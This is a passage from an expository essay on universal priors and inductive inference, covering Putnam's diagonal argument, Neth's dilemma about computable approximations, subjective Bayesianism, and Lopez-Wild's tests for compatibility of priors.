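1. Suppose some program did produce rising approximations to the forecasts. As soon as an approximation passed 1/2, we would know that the forecast itself was above 1/2.
2. The sequence 1111… is computable, so the forecast of another 1 approaches 100% along it. We search until we find a run of ones, say seven of them, after which the forecast of another 1 is above 1/2.
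3. We write these seven ones and then a 0.
4. The sequence 11111110 followed by ones forever is also computable, so we can search again. After, say, twelve more ones, the forecast of a 1 is above 1/2, and we write another 0.
5. We continue in this way forever.

The resulting sequence is computable, yet the predictor assigns each of its infinitely many zeros a lower probability than a one. This is impossible, because the forecasts of a universal prior converge to the correct bits on every computable sequence. So the program can't exist.

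The forecasts are only limit-computable, meaning a program can produce approximations that eventually settle on the right value, though a later one may be worse than an earlier one. Counting all limit-computable predictors as possible methods doesn't help either, because Putnam's construction then works again with an oracle, an imaginary device that can determine whether any given program halts. The same happens at each higher level of a standard hierarchy of uncomputable functions.

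Sterkenburg considers how someone could use a limit-computable predictor in practice. To make a forecast, they must stop calculating at some point. If a computable rule determines when to stop, the resulting predictor is computable and has its own diagonal sequence. If no computable rule does, they can't really use the method. He also considers claiming only reliability, not optimality. But if uncomputable methods are acceptable, a plain mixture of all computable measures is reliable too, and it has no missing probability to explain. He concludes that there can be no universal prediction method.

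### The same conflict in logic

Putnam wanted an inductive logic to have a language rich enough for science and probabilities that are in some sense accessible to people. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, examine how far a prior over logical sentences can meet both demands. They count a language as rich if it contains arithmetic. For accessibility, they treat computable probabilities as the ideal but also consider the much weaker requirement that some formula of arithmetic defines the probabilities.

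In the framework that Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir published in 1982, the probabilities are not even definable by a formula of arithmetic. The framework gives every true sentence of arithmetic probability 1 and every false one probability 0. If a formula defined these probabilities, another formula could pick out the sentences with probability 1, and so define arithmetical truth. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can do this.

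Gaifman and Snir responded by requiring a definition only for simple empirical sentences, such as "toss 7 landed heads", whose probabilities determine all the others. Mercier and colleagues object that this gives up the rich language, because the remaining sentences contain almost no arithmetic. They propose a framework based on what can be proved from the axioms instead of what is true. Some of its priors are definable in arithmetic, but none is computable, for the same reason that Demski's prior isn't.

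### Why optimality doesn't select a pre-prior

Even if we set computability aside and accept that universal priors are optimal, the argument supports all of them, including one defined by a machine that favours grue, because its only premise is that every hypothesis has a positive weight.

The sizes of the guarantees don't settle the choice either. When the weights add up to 1, improving the guarantee for one hypothesis requires worsening it for others. The hypothesis with a 10-bit codeword on Ann's machine had a 110-bit codeword on Bob's, but the lengths might be reversed for another hypothesis. Which machine gives the better guarantee then depends on which hypothesis is true. To prefer one machine, Ann and Bob would need an opinion about which hypothesis is more likely, and the appeal to optimality was supposed to make such opinions unnecessary.

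Sterkenburg adds that computable approximations lack the guarantee, so anyone limited to them needs some other reason to choose among them.

### Neth's dilemma

Neth argues that defenders of universal priors can't combine their replies to the two main objections. Defenders answer the objection that the choice of machine is arbitrary by saying that different universal priors converge, and the objection that nobody can compute a universal prior by saying that people can use computable approximations. According to Neth, these replies conflict because the approximations need not converge with one another.

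His argument starts from Putnam's. Each computable probability measure gives probability zero to its own diagonal sequence but may give positive probability to another measure's diagonal sequence. Two approximations can therefore differ in which events they give positive probability, which violates a condition of the standard convergence theorem.

Laplace's rule and the repaired version can stand in for two approximations. Laplace's rule assigns probability 0 to the bits alternating forever, while the repaired version assigns it 1/2. After 01010101, Laplace's rule predicts a 0 with probability 50%, and the repaired version with probability 99.9%. If the pattern continues, the gap settles at 50 percentage points. The repaired version therefore assigns probability 1/2 to a permanent disagreement between the two.

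Neth cites a general theorem of this kind, which Nielsen and Stewart proved in 2018. If one prior gives a positive probability to something to which another gives probability 0, the first also gives a positive probability to the two becoming polarised. Two priors become polarised if, as they are updated on the same data, one gives some event a probability near 1 and the other gives it a probability near 0. In the example, that event is the bits alternating forever.

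Choosing the right universal machine wouldn't remove the problem, since two ways of approximating the same universal prior can disagree in the same way. If we admitted only approximations that assign probability zero to the same events, those events would include some computable sequences. That would give up the appeal of a universal prior, which is that it assigns every computable sequence a positive probability.

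A defender might say that the uncomputable prior contains her real beliefs and that the approximations are only ways to report them, as 3.14 is for π. Neth doubts that anyone can have such beliefs. Whatever it takes for a person or machine to have a particular prior, it seems plausible that a physical system can represent and act on only a computable one.

The dilemma doesn't show that approximations usually disagree forever. If the data break the alternating pattern even once, Laplace's rule and the repaired version make identical forecasts from then on. Permanent disagreement requires data with a pattern that one approximation can learn and the other can't. Such data may be rare for two approximations that both include many programs. But how rare depends on which patterns occur in the world, so the convergence reply now needs an assumption about those patterns, whereas before it assumed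 only that the source was computable.

### The universal prior as an ideal

Solomonoff thought that his prior could serve as a "gold standard" despite being uncomputable. Philosophers often describe ideals of rationality that no human can meet, such as perfect consistency, and still find them useful as targets. A programmer can approximate the universal prior by limiting how long each program runs and then raising the limit.

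Sterkenburg objects that the advice to approximate a universal prior is too weak to guide anyone. It doesn't specify which of the infinitely many universal priors to approximate, or which approximations are better in the short run. Every computable predictor approximates some universal prior, as we saw with neural networks, so anyone who uses one already follows the advice. He thinks the advice amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible.

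An ideal can still be useful if each step towards it brings some benefit. Someone who removes one contradiction from her beliefs can no longer lose money because of it, even if others remain. Approximations to a universal prior offer less, because a longer calculation may move a forecast away from its final value, and no finite number of steps produces a method that learns every computable pattern. Adding programs lets a reasoner learn more patterns, but which programs she should add first depends on what she expects to find.

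### When coherence is all that reason requires

These results are less troubling for subjective Bayesians, who follow Frank Ramsey, de Finetti and Leonard Savage in holding that reason requires coherent beliefs but no particular prior. On their view, someone who uses the grue machine and updates correctly may be badly wrong about emeralds without being irrational.

Howson defended this position in his book *Hume's Problem* (2000) by comparing Bayesian reasoning to deductive logic. A logician can show that a conclusion follows from some premises without showing that the premises are true. Howson argued that a Bayesian prediction follows from the prior and the data in the same way, and that nobody should expect logic to supply the prior.

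Subjectivists can draw support from the "no-free-lunch" theorems of machine learning. Suppose we have seen nine bits and want to predict the tenth. Any method that always names a bit is right about one of the two possible continuations and wrong about the other, so if we count all sequences equally, it is right exactly half the time. More generally, Sterkenburg states that every learning algorithm relies on restrictive assumptions, which allow it to succeed in some circumstances and make it fail in others.

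But counting all sequences equally is also a choice of prior, and under that prior nobody can learn from experience, so the theorem doesn't show that all priors are equally good. Putnam's argument supports the general lesson without any averaging, because each computable predictor fails on some computable sequence that another predicts perfectly. Neither result conflicts with the regret bound, which guarantees only doing nearly as well as the rest of the pool. Sterkenburg notes that free lunches exist for sufficiently weak notions of success, and this one is weak enough because the whole pool may do badly.

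The no-free-lunch results show that no prior succeeds everywhere, but they do not establish subjectivism, which also claims that no standard of rationality favours one prior over another. A prior could be the most reasonable one even if it sometimes failed.

De Canson (2025), in *Bayesianism and the Inferential Solution to Hume's Problem*, argues against the position on different grounds. She interprets Howson's problem as how to revise the system one brings to the world when new particulars come in. She argues that his solution, updating by Bayes' rule, fails by his own standards because it rests on a widely accepted but mistaken claim about justification. If she is right, the subjectivist can't concede that the prior is unjustified and still claim that the rule for revising it solves the problem of induction.

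De Canson isn't hostile to subjectivism in general. In her thesis, she describes the view as two claims, that people ought to be logically omniscient and that rationality demands nothing more, and notes that both face seemingly conclusive objections. The first claim implies that Mersenne's false belief about 2⁶⁷ − 1 was irrational. In *Why Subjectivism?*, she argues that subjectivism is still attractive under a different conception of rationality from the one its critics assume.

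### Testing a prior against one's expectations

Subjectivists sometimes say that people don't have to choose a prior, because they already have their beliefs. Lopez-Wild, in *Testing for Priors*, replies that people often don't know which prior represents their beliefs. Statisticians who work with infinitely many parameters, for example, usually pick a prior because it is easy to calculate with. He imagines a student about to toss strangely shaped coins from an unfamiliar country. She can't give a probability for every sequence, but she can say that a long run of zeros would surprise her.

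His method turns such judgements into a test. At stage n, the student lists strings that would surprise her, and the sequences that begin with them form a set Uₙ. A program must be able to produce the lists, and each set must lie within the one before. A prior μ is compatible with the test if

μ(Uₙ) ≤ 2⁻ⁿ for every n.

So the prior may give the surprises at stage 1 a total probability of at most 1/2, those at stage 2 at most 1/4, and so on. The following table shows two possible tests applied to three priors. The surprise at stage n is an initial run of n zeros in the fast test and of 2ⁿ − 1 zeros in the slow test.

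| Prior | Probability of starting with k zeros | Fast test | Slow test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 2⁻ᵏ | Passes | Passes |
| Laplace's rule | 1/(k + 1) | Fails at stage 2 (1/3 is more than 1/4) | Passes |
| Any universal prior | Never falls below some positive number | Fails eventually | Fails eventually |

Universal priors fail both tests because they give positive probability to an endless sequence of zeros. They also fail any other test that keeps some computable sequence on its lists at every stage. This seems harsh on a student who only said she would be surprised. Lopez-Wild says that the listed sequences need not be impossible, but a compatible prior must give probability zero to any infinite sequence that stays on the lists forever. Like Carol with the two-headed coin, the student could then never come to believe that the coin always lands the same way.

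Lopez-Wild shows that the compatible priors form an effectively closed set. If a computable prior gives the strings at some stage too much probability, a program will eventually detect this, but in general no program can confirm that a prior will pass all the remaining stages. So the student can discover that a prior conflicts with her expectations, but may never be able to establish that it fits them.

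He also claims to prove that every test has at least one computable compatible prior, so that nobody's expectations are impossible to satisfy. This is false in general, though it holds if the first stage leaves out some computable sequence, because a prior that is certain of that sequence passes every stage. For a counterexample, suppose bit k represents the output of program k, and the test lists, at every stage, all strings that give a wrong bit for some program that halts and prints 0 or 1. As with the sequences that M couldn't cover, no computable sequence avoids all these strings. A compatible prior would have to give them probability zero. If it were computable, we could build a computable sequence that avoids them all by always adding a bit that keeps the probability positive. The proof fails because it divides probability evenly wherever the unlisted strings branch, even though some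 branches later reach a dead end.

Compatibility is also a weak requirement. A prior that assigns probability 1 to the sequence 101010… passes both tests in the table, though the student is unlikely to accept it as her own. Lopez-Wild suggests mixing several compatible priors. The mixture is compatible too, and each prior with positive weight assigns probability 1 to the mixture's forecasts converging with its own. The student must still choose the weights, and Lopez-Wild accepts that objective and subjective Bayesians will still disagree about them. He mentions uniform weights as one option, but these exist only for a finite list of priors.

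Tests that stop after a few stages can nevertheless distinguish between universal machines. Suppose an ordinary machine gives eleven green emeralds a probability of 1/4, and ten green ones followed by a blue one a probability of 1/1000. The grue machine G swaps the two probabilities. Ann's test lists "ten green, then blue" at stages 1 to 9 only, so a compatible prior can give it a probability of at most 1/512. The ordinary machine passes and G fails. Someone who expected the eleventh emerald to be blue would list eleven green ones instead, and only G would pass that test.
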